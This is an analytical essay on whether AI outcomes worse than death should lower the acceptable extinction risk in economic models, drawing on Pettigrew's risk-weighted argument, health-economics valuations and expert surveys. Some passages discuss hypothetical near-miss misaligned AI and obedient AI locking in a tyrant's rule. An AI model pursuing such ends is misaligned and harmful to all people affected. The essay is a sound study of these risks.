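A government also has to decide which risks to spend the money on. With H = 10V, the 0.1% chance of a worse-than-death outcome contributes slightly more to the expected loss than the 0.9% chance of extinction, because the loss is 11 times as large (0.1 × 11 = 1.1, compared with 0.9). If safety spending could reduce only the chance of extinction, the best share in Jones's baseline would be about 15% of GDP. If equally effective spending could reduce only the chance of the worse outcome, the best share would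 be about 17%. Some measures, such as making AI systems easier to correct, might reduce both risks. Others, such as preventing a small group from taking control of an obedient AI, might mainly reduce the chance of permanent oppression, and a model in which extinction is the only catastrophe would count little of that benefit.

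## Can outcomes worse than death justify taking more risk of extinction?

In the calculations so far, only AI can lead to an outcome worse than death. But a lasting tyranny doesn't require superintelligence, and good AI might help prevent one. Bostrom describes the choice as between different risky paths, and suggests that superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter other dangers.

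Let h0 be the probability of the worse-than-death outcome without AI, and let V0 now be welfare without AI if that outcome doesn't happen. The planner should adopt AI if

(1 − e − h) × V1 − h × H ≥ (1 − h0) × V0 − h0 × H

The highest acceptable extinction risk is then

e ≤ δ* − h + h0 × V0/V1 − (h − h0) × H/V1

If H is large, the last term matters most, and its sign depends on whether AI makes the terrible outcome more or less likely. The table uses Jones's 4.9% cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth.

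| Chance of the worse-than-death outcome | Highest e if H = V1 | If H = 10V1 | If H = 100V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises it from 0.1% to 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | reject AI even if e is zero |
| AI lowers it from 0.3% to 0.1% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 25% |

With H = 100V1, the planner rejects AI outright if it raises the probability of permanent misery by 0.2 percentage points, but accepts five times Jones's extinction risk if AI lowers that probability by the same amount. The possibility of permanent misery is therefore a reason for caution only if AI makes it more likely.

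The comparison also depends on when the misery would start. Suppose an AI catastrophe would happen immediately, while the tyranny that might arise without AI would begin in 50 years. At Jones's total discount rate of 2%, misery that starts in 50 years counts for 37% as much as misery that starts now. A 0.3% chance of the delayed misery is then equivalent to about a 0.11% chance of immediate misery, so an AI that lowers the chance to 0.1%, but with the misery starting immediately, has almost no advantage left.

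If h0 is 0.3% and H is more than about 316 times V1, the future without AI has a negative expected value. The planner would then prefer certain, painless extinction to carrying on without AI, even though carrying on would almost certainly go well.

### A long future as a bad bet

The philosopher Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, reaches a similar conclusion without giving misery so much more weight than happiness. Pettigrew addresses the argument to longtermists, who think the most urgent priority is to give humanity a long and good future. Pettigrew compares four futures, measuring their value in years of extremely happy human life.

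| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | about 99.9% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion |

In each of the long futures, 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. In the miserable one, most people suffer constantly, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. Pettigrew admits that the probabilities are very speculative.

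A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 6 in 10 billion. It raises the probability of the long happy future by 3 in 10 billion, the mediocre one by 2 and the miserable one by 1, because an attempt to make the future long and happy may make it long without making it happy. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. It raises the probability of extinction by 6 in 10 billion and lowers the probability of each of the other futures by 2 in 10 billion. By expected utility, the Happy Future Fund is the best choice and the Quiet End Foundation is the worst.

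Pettigrew replaces expected utility with a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak, risk-weighted expected utility. To apply it, list a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and start with the utility of the worst. For each step up, add the gain in utility, multiplied by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. With three outcomes, this gives

u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

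R rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(x) = x, the rule is the same as expected utility. If R(x) = x^1.5, better outcomes get less weight than their probability, and worse ones get more.

Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same utility from every new species she sees. One nature reserve is certain to show her 49 new species, and another offers a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of none. Expected utility favours the second reserve, 50 to 49. With R(x) = x^1.5, the second reserve is worth only 0.5^1.5 × 100, or about 35, so she chooses the first. Her risk aversion differs from the kind γ measures in Jones's models, which arises because extra consumption adds less and less utility.

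Even a moderate-sounding exponent of 1.5 has a drastic effect on small probabilities. R turns the one-in-a-million chance of the long happy future into one in a billion. The one-in-a-billion chance of the miserable future becomes 1.5 in a billion, because that future is at the bottom of the list. The happy future is 1,000 times more likely, yet the miserable one gets more weight. The ranking of the charities therefore reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last.

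The same rule changes Jones's single gamble much less. With R(x) = x^1.5, the extinction cutoff falls from 4.9% to 3.3%. If there is no extinction risk and H = 10V1, the highest acceptable h falls from 0.45% to 0.30%. The good outcome in that gamble is very likely, so the rule takes little weight away from it, whereas Pettigrew's result depends on the best future being unlikely.

In the original numbers, the Quiet End Foundation takes as much probability from the happy future as from the miserable one, although the happy one is far more likely. Pettigrew changed this in a revised version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), in which each charity changes the other probabilities in proportion to their size. The happy future now has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. An exponent of 1.5 still favours the Quiet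 End Foundation, and Pettigrew finds that this holds for any starting probability of extinction.

Other changes reverse the result. At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund would win if art, science and similar achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It would also win if the miserable future's probability were 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 10 million. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of three.

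A large H can lead to the same conclusion without Buchak's rule. With the revised probabilities, expected utility favours the Quiet End Foundation if the miserable future is more than about 100 times as bad as the happy one is good. Pettigrew assumes the two futures' values are equally far from zero, but notes that some people think pain can be more extreme than pleasure.

### Whose attitude to risk?

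So far, the argument applies only to risk-averse people, but Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example of eight climbers roped together on a mountain. Their leader has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where a fall would badly injure them all. They agree on the odds and on how much they want to reach the summit, but three are risk-averse and would turn back, while five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm people should reflect a mixture of their attitudes to risk, with extra weight for the more cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who doesn't mind risk may have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

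Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, doubt that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They point out that our choices affect which people will exist, so there is no fixed group of future people whose attitudes we could follow. They also argue that even if we should be very risk-averse, we shouldn't work to hasten extinction, because we could try to make the miserable future less likely instead. In the revised paper, Pettigrew tests this by having both charities also spend money on making any surviving future better. As the improvement grows, the Happy Future Fund soon comes out ahead at an exponent of 1.5, but at an exponent of 2 even a large improvement isn't enough.

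Respecting people's attitudes to risk can also conflict with maximizing total welfare. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a coin toss determines the welfare of Ann, who is neutral about risk, and Bob, who is slightly averse to it. Under option A, Ann gets 12 or −8 and Bob gets 0. Under option B, Bob gets 12 or −8 and Ann gets 1. Both prefer A, but B has the higher total however the coin lands. Pettigrew replies that any sensible rule applied to total welfare, including expected utility, would choose B. Mogensen uses a similar case against the argument. If we should be cautious because we respect what people would choose, we should give them A, and that reason doesn't support applying a cautious rule to the total. We also can't simply add up how each person would value the gamble, because someone who may never exist has no defined level of welfare in some outcomes.

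Mogensen also denies that extinction is a safe option. Animals would remain, and a misaligned AI that had killed us might go on to do things that are much harder to predict than what humans would do. There may also be life elsewhere in the universe, and under Buchak's rule, uncertainty about its welfare affects choices on Earth. Mogensen illustrates this with R(x) = x², which makes a certain gain of 2 better than an equal chance of 1 or 4, which is worth 1.75. But suppose the rest of the world contains 0, 5 or 10 units of welfare, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The total is then uncertain whichever option you choose, and it is worth 5.57 with the gamble and 5.4 with the certain gain.

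Mogensen then applies this to Pettigrew's revised numbers. If there is a 20% chance that life elsewhere has a total welfare of 10^25, a 20% chance that the total is −10^25, and a 60% chance that there is no such life, a risk-averse person prefers human survival even at an exponent of 21. Without this uncertainty, a risk-averse person prefers extinction once the exponent is above about 1.38. Mogensen calls the assumption very crude, and it seems strange that our choice should depend on the welfare of aliens. But that dependence comes from Buchak's rule, so its strangeness is also a reason to doubt the rule.

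Another reason to doubt the rule is that it can lead Sheila to make two choices that together leave her worse off. Suppose she faces a second choice, between 49 certain species and a reserve that has 100 in exactly the case where the first risky reserve has none. Choosing the safe option both times gives her 98 species, while taking both risks guarantees 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices in advance, she can plan ahead and see all 100, and that if she doesn't, she has done nothing irrational. Some people would explain her caution by saying that she gets less out of each extra bird, which expected utility can handle. Pettigrew responds with a set of choices, described by the economist Maurice Allais, that many people find reasonable but that no assignment of utilities can reproduce.

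Many readers will instead treat the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is false. Pettigrew expects this, and says they may reject the longtermists' account of what is valuable or the idea that only outcomes matter morally. He is agnostic about which conclusion to draw, though in the first version he hoped the argument was wrong somewhere. He argues that appealing to people's rights may not settle the matter, because most moral theories allow overriding rights when the stakes are very high. But the ranking reverses when a made-up probability changes by a factor of three, which makes it a poor basis for overriding anyone's right to live.

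### When alignment almost works

Even without Buchak's rule, preventing extinction can keep terrible futures possible. According to Sotala and Gloor, most work on superintelligence took the worst case to be extinction caused by an AI indifferent to people. The usual example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It would kill everyone but would have no particular reason to create anything that suffers.

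An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that an AI whose goals are almost right could be worse than one whose goals are unrelated to human values. In its first example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it creates whatever people hate most, and a more accurate description makes the result worse. In the second, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illness.

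In ordinary life, an almost-right instruction can do more harm than gibberish. In 2016, a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff told a colleague that a hacker's email was "legitimate". He said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake let hackers into the campaign chairman's account.

The essay suggests that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. With no research, AI isn't aimed at human values, so it can't narrowly miss them, and with perfect research it is fully aligned with them. More research therefore raises this risk only if we are still on the rising part of the curve, and nobody knows whether we are. The essay also suggests that near misses may not be worse overall. An indifferent AI might simulate suffering minds whenever that was useful, while an almost-aligned one might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony.

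An AI that obeys only a few rulers could also be worse than an indifferent one, which would kill the rulers along with everyone else. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that even an AI that follows the values of society as a whole could lock in today's moral failings, including practices that cause large-scale suffering.

A simple test shows when a safety measure does more harm than good. Suppose it lowers the probability of extinction by a and raises the probability of the worse-than-death outcome by b. Expected welfare with AI then changes by

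a × V1 − b × (V1 + H)

Apart from its cost, the measure helps only if

a > b × (1 + H/V1)

Suppose alignment research lowers e from 10% to 6% but raises h from 0.1% to 0.4%. If H = 10V1, the 0.3-point rise in h cancels 3.3 points of the 4-point fall in e, so the research still helps. If H = 100V1, the same rise is as bad as adding about 30 points of extinction risk, so the research does serious harm. The research breaks even when H is about 12 times V1.

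Only the ratio matters, not the size of the measure. If H = 10V1, research is worthwhile as long as fewer than 1 in 11 of the futures it saves from extinction turn out worse than death. If H = 100V1, the limit is 1 in 101. Someone who thinks that near misses are rare, or only moderately bad, can therefore support alignment research.

Some measures don't involve this trade-off. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* gives the example of protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, who could reveal several kinds of danger early. It says that defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, by contrast, mainly reduce the risk of extinction. But b isn't necessarily above zero for these defences, since they needn't make tyranny more likely.

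### What enforcing a pause could cost

That essay also lists a pause in AI development among the measures that help against both extinction and totalitarianism, because a pause gives the world more time to prepare. Bostrom's worry about the apparatus needed to enforce a pause is a reason against one. The test can be used to weigh these two considerations.

In one of Bostrom's examples, the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, so a one-year pause lowers it by 2 percentage points. If H = V1, the pause helps as long as it raises the chance of permanent tyranny by less than 1 percentage point. That limit falls to 0.18 points if H = 10V1 and 0.02 points if H = 100V1.

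Only the net change in h matters. If AI itself carries a 1% risk of a worse-than-death outcome and the pause cuts that risk by a tenth, the limit on what enforcement can add to h at H = 10V1 is 0.28 percentage points instead of 0.18.

A longer pause is harder to justify. Suppose enforcement adds 0.1 points to h every year and the pause doesn't reduce h in any other way. With H = 10V1, each year of enforcement does as much harm as 1.1 points of extinction risk. The first year of the pause removes 2 points of extinction risk, the sixth about 1.2, and the seventh less than 1.1. The planner should therefore end the pause after six years, even though the extinction risk from AI would still be almost 11%.

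These figures exclude people who die while waiting for better medicine. In Bostrom's model without discounting, which counts only people alive now, those deaths cancel nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause, so even a small increase in totalitarian risk would outweigh what remains. A planner who also cares about future generations would give these deaths less relative weight.

How much a pause raises h depends on who enforces it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to spend its lead on safety, since this requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But the lead may be only a few months. A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer but would carry greater risks of militarization and coups. An international ban with effective inspections might avoid secret military projects, but Bostrom thinks the worldwide enforcement it needs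 could eventually lead to global totalitarianism.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, so the argument doesn't show that a pause would fail the test. He also describes a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. With H = 10V1, a one-year agreement that lowered extinction risk by 2 points would have to raise the chance of permanent tyranny by about 1 in 550 to do more harm than good. That seems a large increase to expect from temporary inspections of a few data centres, but much less so from a permanent worldwide ban on AI research.

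## How bad and how likely are outcomes worse than death?

How much a worse-than-death outcome changes the acceptable level of AI risk depends on the outcome's probability, h, and how far below extinction it lies, H. Nobody has measured H for a permanent tyranny or a world of suffering machines. But health economists have asked thousands of people how bad life with illness can get, because health services have to choose between treatments that relieve suffering and treatments that save lives. Their scale sets death at zero, as the models of AI risk do, but also includes negative values.

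### Trading years of life

Health economists count benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, a year of being dead counts as 0, and a year of illness usually falls in between. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes how this works in Britain, where NICE judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service. Patients fill in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version offers three answers to each question and the newer one offers five, so they can describe 243 and 3,125 states of health respectively. A "value set" then converts each state into a number, which researchers estimate by interviewing the general public.

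The usual interview method is the time trade-off. People imagine living in some state of health for ten years and then dying, and say how many years in full health would be just as good. If they answer seven, the state has a value of 7/10, or 0.7.

This doesn't work for states so bad that people would rather die immediately. For these, interviewers in the original UK study, in the 1990s, offered a choice between immediate death and a life that starts with 10 − x years in the bad state and continues with x years in full health. They varied x until the person found both options equally good. Death is worth zero, so the ten years must also add up to zero:

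(10 − x) × v + x × 1 = 0

The value of the bad state is therefore v = −x/(10 − x). *A uniform Time Trade Off method* (Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of someone who considers six years in a state followed by four healthy years equivalent to immediate death. Here x is 4, so the state has a value of −4/6, or about −0.67.

The bad years come first because, in an earlier version of the method that put the healthy years first, people might have planned to enjoy those years and then kill themselves before the bad ones began. But *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead* (Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya, 2008) points out that the new order has its own problem, because some people don't believe that anyone could go from such a terrible state to full health.

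In the original study's value set, the worst possible state, with the most severe answer to every question, has a value of −0.594. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018) reports a later set for England, in which the lowest value is −0.285 and only 5.1% of states are worse than dead, compared with more than a third in the original set. NICE didn't adopt the later set because independent reviewers had concerns about the data and the modelling. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest set, which is based on interviews with 1,200 adults in 2023 and has a lowest value of −0.567. NICE began to implement it in August 2026, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026).

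A value of −0.567 means that ten years in the worst state would cancel out almost six years in full health. This is much milder than most of the values of H in the earlier examples. But these figures are averages, and researchers limited how far any one person could lower the average.

### How −39 became −1

The lowest individual answer in the original UK study was −39. It meant that three months in the bad state, followed by nine years and nine months in full health, was no better than immediate death (−9.75/0.25 = −39).

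The figure depends on the design of the interview as well as on the illness. People could trade time only in three-month steps. Tilling and colleagues calculate that the lowest possible answer would have been −9 with one-year steps and −119 with one-month steps. If someone would not accept the state for even a moment, their answer implies that it is infinitely bad. One such answer would make the sample's average infinitely bad too, so researchers replace it with the lowest value their steps allow.

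A single extreme answer can dominate an average even if it is finite. If 99 people value a state at 0.2 and one person values it at −39, the average is −0.19, so the state counts as worse than death although 99 of the 100 people consider it better than death. To prevent this, the UK researchers replaced every negative value v with v/(1 − v), which is always above −1. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* reports the same procedure, in which −39 becomes −0.975.

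Because v is −x/(10 − x), the new value is −x/10. It no longer measures how much healthy time would make up for a year in the bad state, although its formula resembles the one for states better than death. A state with a raw value of −1 is as bad as full health is good, yet its new value is only −0.5. The rescaling also changes the distances between states. QALY calculations treat an improvement from −0.9 to −0.8 on the new scale as equal to one from −0.2 to −0.1, but on the old scale the first is an improvement from −9 to −4 and the second is from −0.25 to about −0.11.

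The same rescaling would greatly affect the rule for adopting AI, in which each percentage point of h counts as 1 + H/V1 percentage points toward the extinction cutoff. If full health represents life after AI goes well, and the bad outcome would last as long and affect as many people, then H/V1 is the value of the bad state without its minus sign. The last column of the table uses Jones's 4.9% cutoff and assumes no risk of extinction.

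| Value of the bad state | Weight on h | Highest acceptable h |
|---|---|---|
| −39 (lowest raw answer) | 40 | 0.12% |
| −0.975 (the same answer, rescaled) | 2.0 | 2.5% |
| −0.594 (worst state, original UK set) | 1.6 | 3.1% |
| −0.567 (worst state, newest UK set) | 1.6 | 3.1% |
| −0.285 (worst state, 2018 England set) | 1.3 | 3.8% |

The first two rows describe the same person's opinion of the same state. Rescaling that opinion makes the planner willing to accept about 20 times as much risk. Anyone who uses health economics' lower limit of −1 in a model of AI risk would therefore be adopting a number chosen for statistical convenience, not a finding about how bad life can be.

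The figure of −39 may still be wrong, because an answer at the very end of the scale may express horror or confusion more than a considered trade. Tilling and colleagues cite Richardson and Hawthorne, who believe that nobody can experience a state as bad as −1 and propose a limit of −0.25. Devlin and colleagues see no theoretical basis for any limit and give torture as a case that might fall below −1. On their account, living to 53 in full health, spending a year at −3 and dying at 54 is as good as living in full health and dying at 50. Giving up three healthy years to avoid one year of torture doesn't sound absurd.

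Devlin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by putting healthy years, known as lead time, before the bad state. People can then give up some of the lead time to avoid the bad state, and one formula covers states better and worse than death. In their trial with 109 people in South Yorkshire, 15 healthy years came before ten bad ones, so the lowest possible value was −1.5. They asked anyone who gave up all 15 years whether they would still rather die immediately than live 20 healthy years followed by five bad ones. They coded a yes as −4, so the design again determined the bottom of the scale.

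The interviews for the newest UK set used a "composite" method, which uses the standard task for states better than death and lead time for the others. Researchers who analyse such interviews normally treat −1 as the lowest answer. The negative answers may carry little information. *Censoring Time Trade-off Values at 0 Versus at −1* cites evidence that they barely become more negative as the health state worsens, and explores setting them all to zero.

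*A threshold explanation for the lack of variation* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022) argues that this evidence is misleading. It proposes that each person has a threshold of severity beyond which they would rather be dead. As a state gets worse, more people cross their threshold, and those who have just crossed it give answers just below zero. This keeps the average of the negative answers flat, even if each person's answers fall steadily. If this explanation is right, setting negative answers to zero would discard information about severity.

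Of 369 time trade-off studies that Tilling and colleagues reviewed, 333 assumed that every health state was better than death. More than half of the 369 only asked people to value their own current health, and the assumption may have been harmless in many of those. Even so, models of AI risk aren't unusual in treating death as the worst possible outcome.

### Does death have to be on the scale?

Some health economists would like to remove death from these interviews. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020) argue in *Drop Dead* that researchers in the early 1970s chose arbitrarily to give death a value of zero. One of the first health indexes measured how well people could carry out daily activities, and death was the bottom of that scale because the dead can't carry out any. Torrance and colleagues then allowed for "fates 'worse than death', if they exist" but kept death at zero, which left the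 scale without a lower limit.

The zero of a utility scale can be set anywhere, and Sampson and colleagues suggest points other than death, such as the worst imaginable state of health, unconsciousness or sleep. If a treatment improves someone's health without changing how long they live, its benefit is the difference between two states, which doesn't depend on where death falls on the scale.

Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier defend the convention of giving being dead a value of zero. As their university hospital, Radboudumc (2018), summarizes the argument, a QALY is a value multiplied by a length of time, so a state can have a value of zero only if its duration doesn't matter to people. Being dead is the only state that qualifies. The worst imaginable state of health doesn't, because ten years in it are clearly not the same as one.

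Each side is partly right. The zero of the scale can go anywhere, but someone still has to estimate how death compares with the other states. Suppose the worst imaginable state is 0, full health is 1, and people place being dead at 0.4. A treatment that raises ten years of life from 0.5 to 0.7 produces a gain of (0.7 − 0.5) × 10 = 2. Another that gives ten years at 0.7 to someone who would otherwise be dead produces a gain of (0.7 − 0.4) × 10 = 3. If death were 0 instead and full health stayed at 1, the gains would be about 3.3 and 5, and the second would still be one and a half times the first.

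If analysts leave the worst state at 0 and also give dead people 0 QALYs, no state can be worse than death. Keeping someone alive in the worst imaginable state for ten years then has a value of 0 instead of −4, and the second treatment gains 7 instead of 3. Sampson and colleagues can reply that a health service should measure health rather than how much people want to be alive. But a comparison between extinction and permanent misery depends on people's preference between life and death.

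In practice, large sums of money depend on how illness is valued relative to death. NICE reports how the newest value set would have affected 39 past decisions. The cost of gaining one QALY would have fallen by a median of 12% for cancer medicines and risen by a median of 59% for medicines for other diseases that improve patients' quality of life but don't extend their lives.

### What seriously ill patients think

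Most people in these interviews are healthy. Emily Rubin, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and two colleagues put a simpler question to seriously ill people. Between July 2015 and March 2016, they asked 180 hospital patients to rate ten conditions. The patients were at least 60 years old and had advanced cancer or severe heart or lung disease. The five possible answers ran from "worse than death" through "neither better nor worse than death" to "much better than death". Rubin describes the study in CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*

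*What's worse than death?* (Advisory Board, 2016) gives rounded results for six of the conditions, and *Worse than death?...Dependence* (Albert, 2016) gives an upper limit for three others.

| Condition | Patients who rated it equal to or worse than death |
|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | about 70% |
| Relying on a breathing machine | about 70% |
| Being unable to get out of bed | about 70% |
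| Being confused all the time | about 60% |
| Relying on a feeding tube | about 55% |
| Needing care around the clock | more than 50% |
| Using a wheelchair, constant moderate pain, or being at home all day | less than 15% each |

These figures combine "worse than death" with "neither better nor worse". More than half of the patients chose "worse than death" itself for incontinence and breathing machines, according to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*. Fewer than 5% did so for a wheelchair.

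The patients feared helplessness more than moderate pain. In a later study, researchers interviewed 29 seriously ill older people living at home (SAGE Palliative Medicine, 2022). The most common features of the states they considered equal to or worse than death were being a burden to loved ones and being unable to maintain human connections. Life under an oppressive regime could easily involve losing human connections. Fear of being a burden is a concern for other people, so it doesn't really measure how bad the state would be for the person in it.

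Rubin advises against taking the ratings literally. The patients had to judge a single problem in isolation, which tends to make it seem worse than it would as part of a whole life. Most of them weren't living with the conditions they rated, and people often adapt to things they expected to find unbearable. Advisory Board mentions a 2004 study in which most healthy people said they would refuse medical treatment that would prolong a life of low quality, but almost all the dying people who had such a life said they would accept any treatment that gave them even a few more days.

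Circumstances that don't appear in the EQ-5D also affect the answers. In *Does context matter?*, people in the UK rated 12.2% of health states as worse than death when they knew nothing else about the situation. The share rose to 24.6% when they imagined having three months to live and limited support. It rose from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia and from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland.

All of this is weak evidence about torture or servitude, and it's hard to say whether it overstates or understates how bad they would be. The EQ-5D has no question about captivity, humiliation or fear of other people. Sick people usually have others trying to help them, and can often refuse the treatment that keeps them alive. Adaptation suggests that people exaggerate how bad an illness would be, but a torturer can change the method whenever the victim gets used to it. The interviews also cover states lasting ten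 years at most, so they don't show how much worse the same state would be if it could never end.

Many people, including seriously ill people, think that some lives are worse than death, even in conditions much milder than any described in the literature on s-risks. A model that gives every possible life a higher utility than death contradicts this judgment.

### What experts count as a catastrophe

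The many published estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe rarely isolate outcomes worse than extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. They imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

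A respondent who expected AI to create a permanent hell would presumably have put that probability under "extremely bad", together with painless extinction. A separate question in the survey explicitly grouped "human extinction" with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

The result depends heavily on how the 5% is divided between these outcomes. If all of it is extinction, the risk is just above Jones's 4.9% cutoff. If a tenth of it is a worse-than-death outcome with H equal to 10V1, the total is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, about twice the cutoff.

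Other forecasters have used narrower definitions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These definitions count only deaths, so a worldwide slave state that kept everyone alive would not be a catastrophe. The AI experts in this forecasting tournament gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and 12% that it would cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38% and about 2%.

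Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, but don't rank them. They say permanent disempowerment could happen "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". The category therefore includes both comfortable lives and captivity. They give no probabilities, because they think each step from a first failure to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence.

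Numerical estimates for s-risks are even scarcer. Pettigrew assigned probabilities to a long and miserable future, but only as illustrations. Grey and Segerie say only that some researchers think s-risks deserve consideration because the stakes are high and the outcomes irreversible.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. The estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. Caplan thought such a regime might be worse than extinction. The estimate is one person's guess, predates modern AI, and covers every way such a government could arise.

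Converting an estimate like this to h also requires knowing what fraction of these regimes would make typical lives worse than death. If one in ten did, 5% would become 0.5%, slightly more than the 0.45% that Jones's planner would accept with H equal to 10V1. If one in a hundred did, it would become 0.05%, well within the limit. The rule also counts only the difference that AI makes, and misery that begins centuries from now hardly matters to a planner who discounts at 2% a year. The decision can therefore depend on a fraction that these surveys don't measure, and the arguments for and against expecting such outcomes are mostly about its size.

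### Why anyone would create or allow such a future

The least speculative worry is a cruel ruler. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all gained control of large countries, so cruel people can gain power. Even the worst dictators have needed soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders, and the dictators have all eventually died. Obedient AI could replace these people and keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that it would be technically possible for institutions run by human-level AI to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or more. That doesn't tell us how likely anyone is to set up such an institution, or whether its goals would be cruel.

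Conflict is a second route to outcomes worse than death. If one side in a dispute cares about people, the other can gain leverage by threatening to hurt them. If the threat fails, the side that made it may carry it out so that its next threat is believed, even if neither side wanted anyone to suffer. Advanced AI systems might be better than humans at finding agreements and checking that others keep them, which would make threats less useful, but nobody knows whether this would outweigh the danger from threats.

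Suffering could also be a by-product. Besides artificial minds that work under terrible conditions, Grey and Segerie mention detailed simulations of evolution and experiments that test theories of consciousness. Either might unintentionally create millions of suffering digital beings. A near miss in alignment could also cause suffering that nobody wanted. The people in charge might not notice the suffering, since they would have no agreed way to tell whether a program can suffer.

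The main reason for optimism is that very few people want others to suffer for its own sake. Many more want people to be happy, and most AI systems with goals unrelated to ours would have no reason to want either. Suffering also wouldn't obviously make a digital worker more useful. If a mind that enjoys its work performs as well as one that hates it, a little concern for its welfare would be enough reason to choose the one that enjoys it.

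Participants in the discussion of Bostrom's paper noted that servitude would lose its usual economic purpose if machines did every job better than humans. But rulers would also lose a reason to treat people well. Until now they have needed healthy workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and have had to worry about strikes and revolts. A ruler who needs nothing from the population can ignore it. Such neglect would more often end in death than in permanent misery, though, because keeping people alive against their will takes effort.

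These considerations suggest that outcomes worse than death are considerably less likely than extinction, at least for humans, but not that their probability is negligible. A planner with H equal to 10V1 would want h to be below half a percent, and one would have to be unusually confident to say that cruelty, conflict and carelessness together contribute less than that. The uncertainty is greater for digital minds, because it is also unclear whether they can suffer and how much their suffering should count.

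### Would people choose extinction over a permanent dystopia?

Published surveys don't seem to ask directly how bad or how likely outcomes worse than death are. The nearest evidence comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which asked people in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants thought extinction was the worst of the three. But most also thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater than the difference between 80% and everyone dying, so they didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad.

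That changed when the researchers told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was better than the present in every way. Most people then thought that the step from 80% of people dying to everyone dying was the greater one. Their view of extinction depended on what it would prevent, so a description of permanent misery would probably make extinction seem less bad. It is unknown how many people would prefer extinction to such a future.

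The hospital patients were choosing only for themselves. Someone who would rather die than live on a breathing machine may not want to make that decision for eight billion others, some of whom would disagree, or for people who haven't been born. A useful survey would need to separate "I would rather be dead" from "humanity should end". It would also need to specify how many people are miserable and whether they could ever escape, because choosing a dystopia with even a small chance of escape is different from choosing one that is certain to last.

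## Should welfare have a lower bound, and where?

Removing the models' lower bound on welfare would let them represent futures worse than extinction. But a tiny probability of a terrible enough outcome would then determine their conclusions, regardless of the benefits of AI or the risk of extinction.

Under the adoption rule, with Jones's 4.9% cutoff and no risk of extinction, the highest acceptable probability of a worse-than-death outcome, h, is 0.45% if H is ten times V1, 0.005% if H is 1,000 times V1, and about 1 in 20 million if H is a million times V1. The acceptable probability approaches zero as H grows. It's hard to imagine evidence that could show h to be below 1 in 20 million, so a planner who puts no limit on H would reject AI whatever its benefits.

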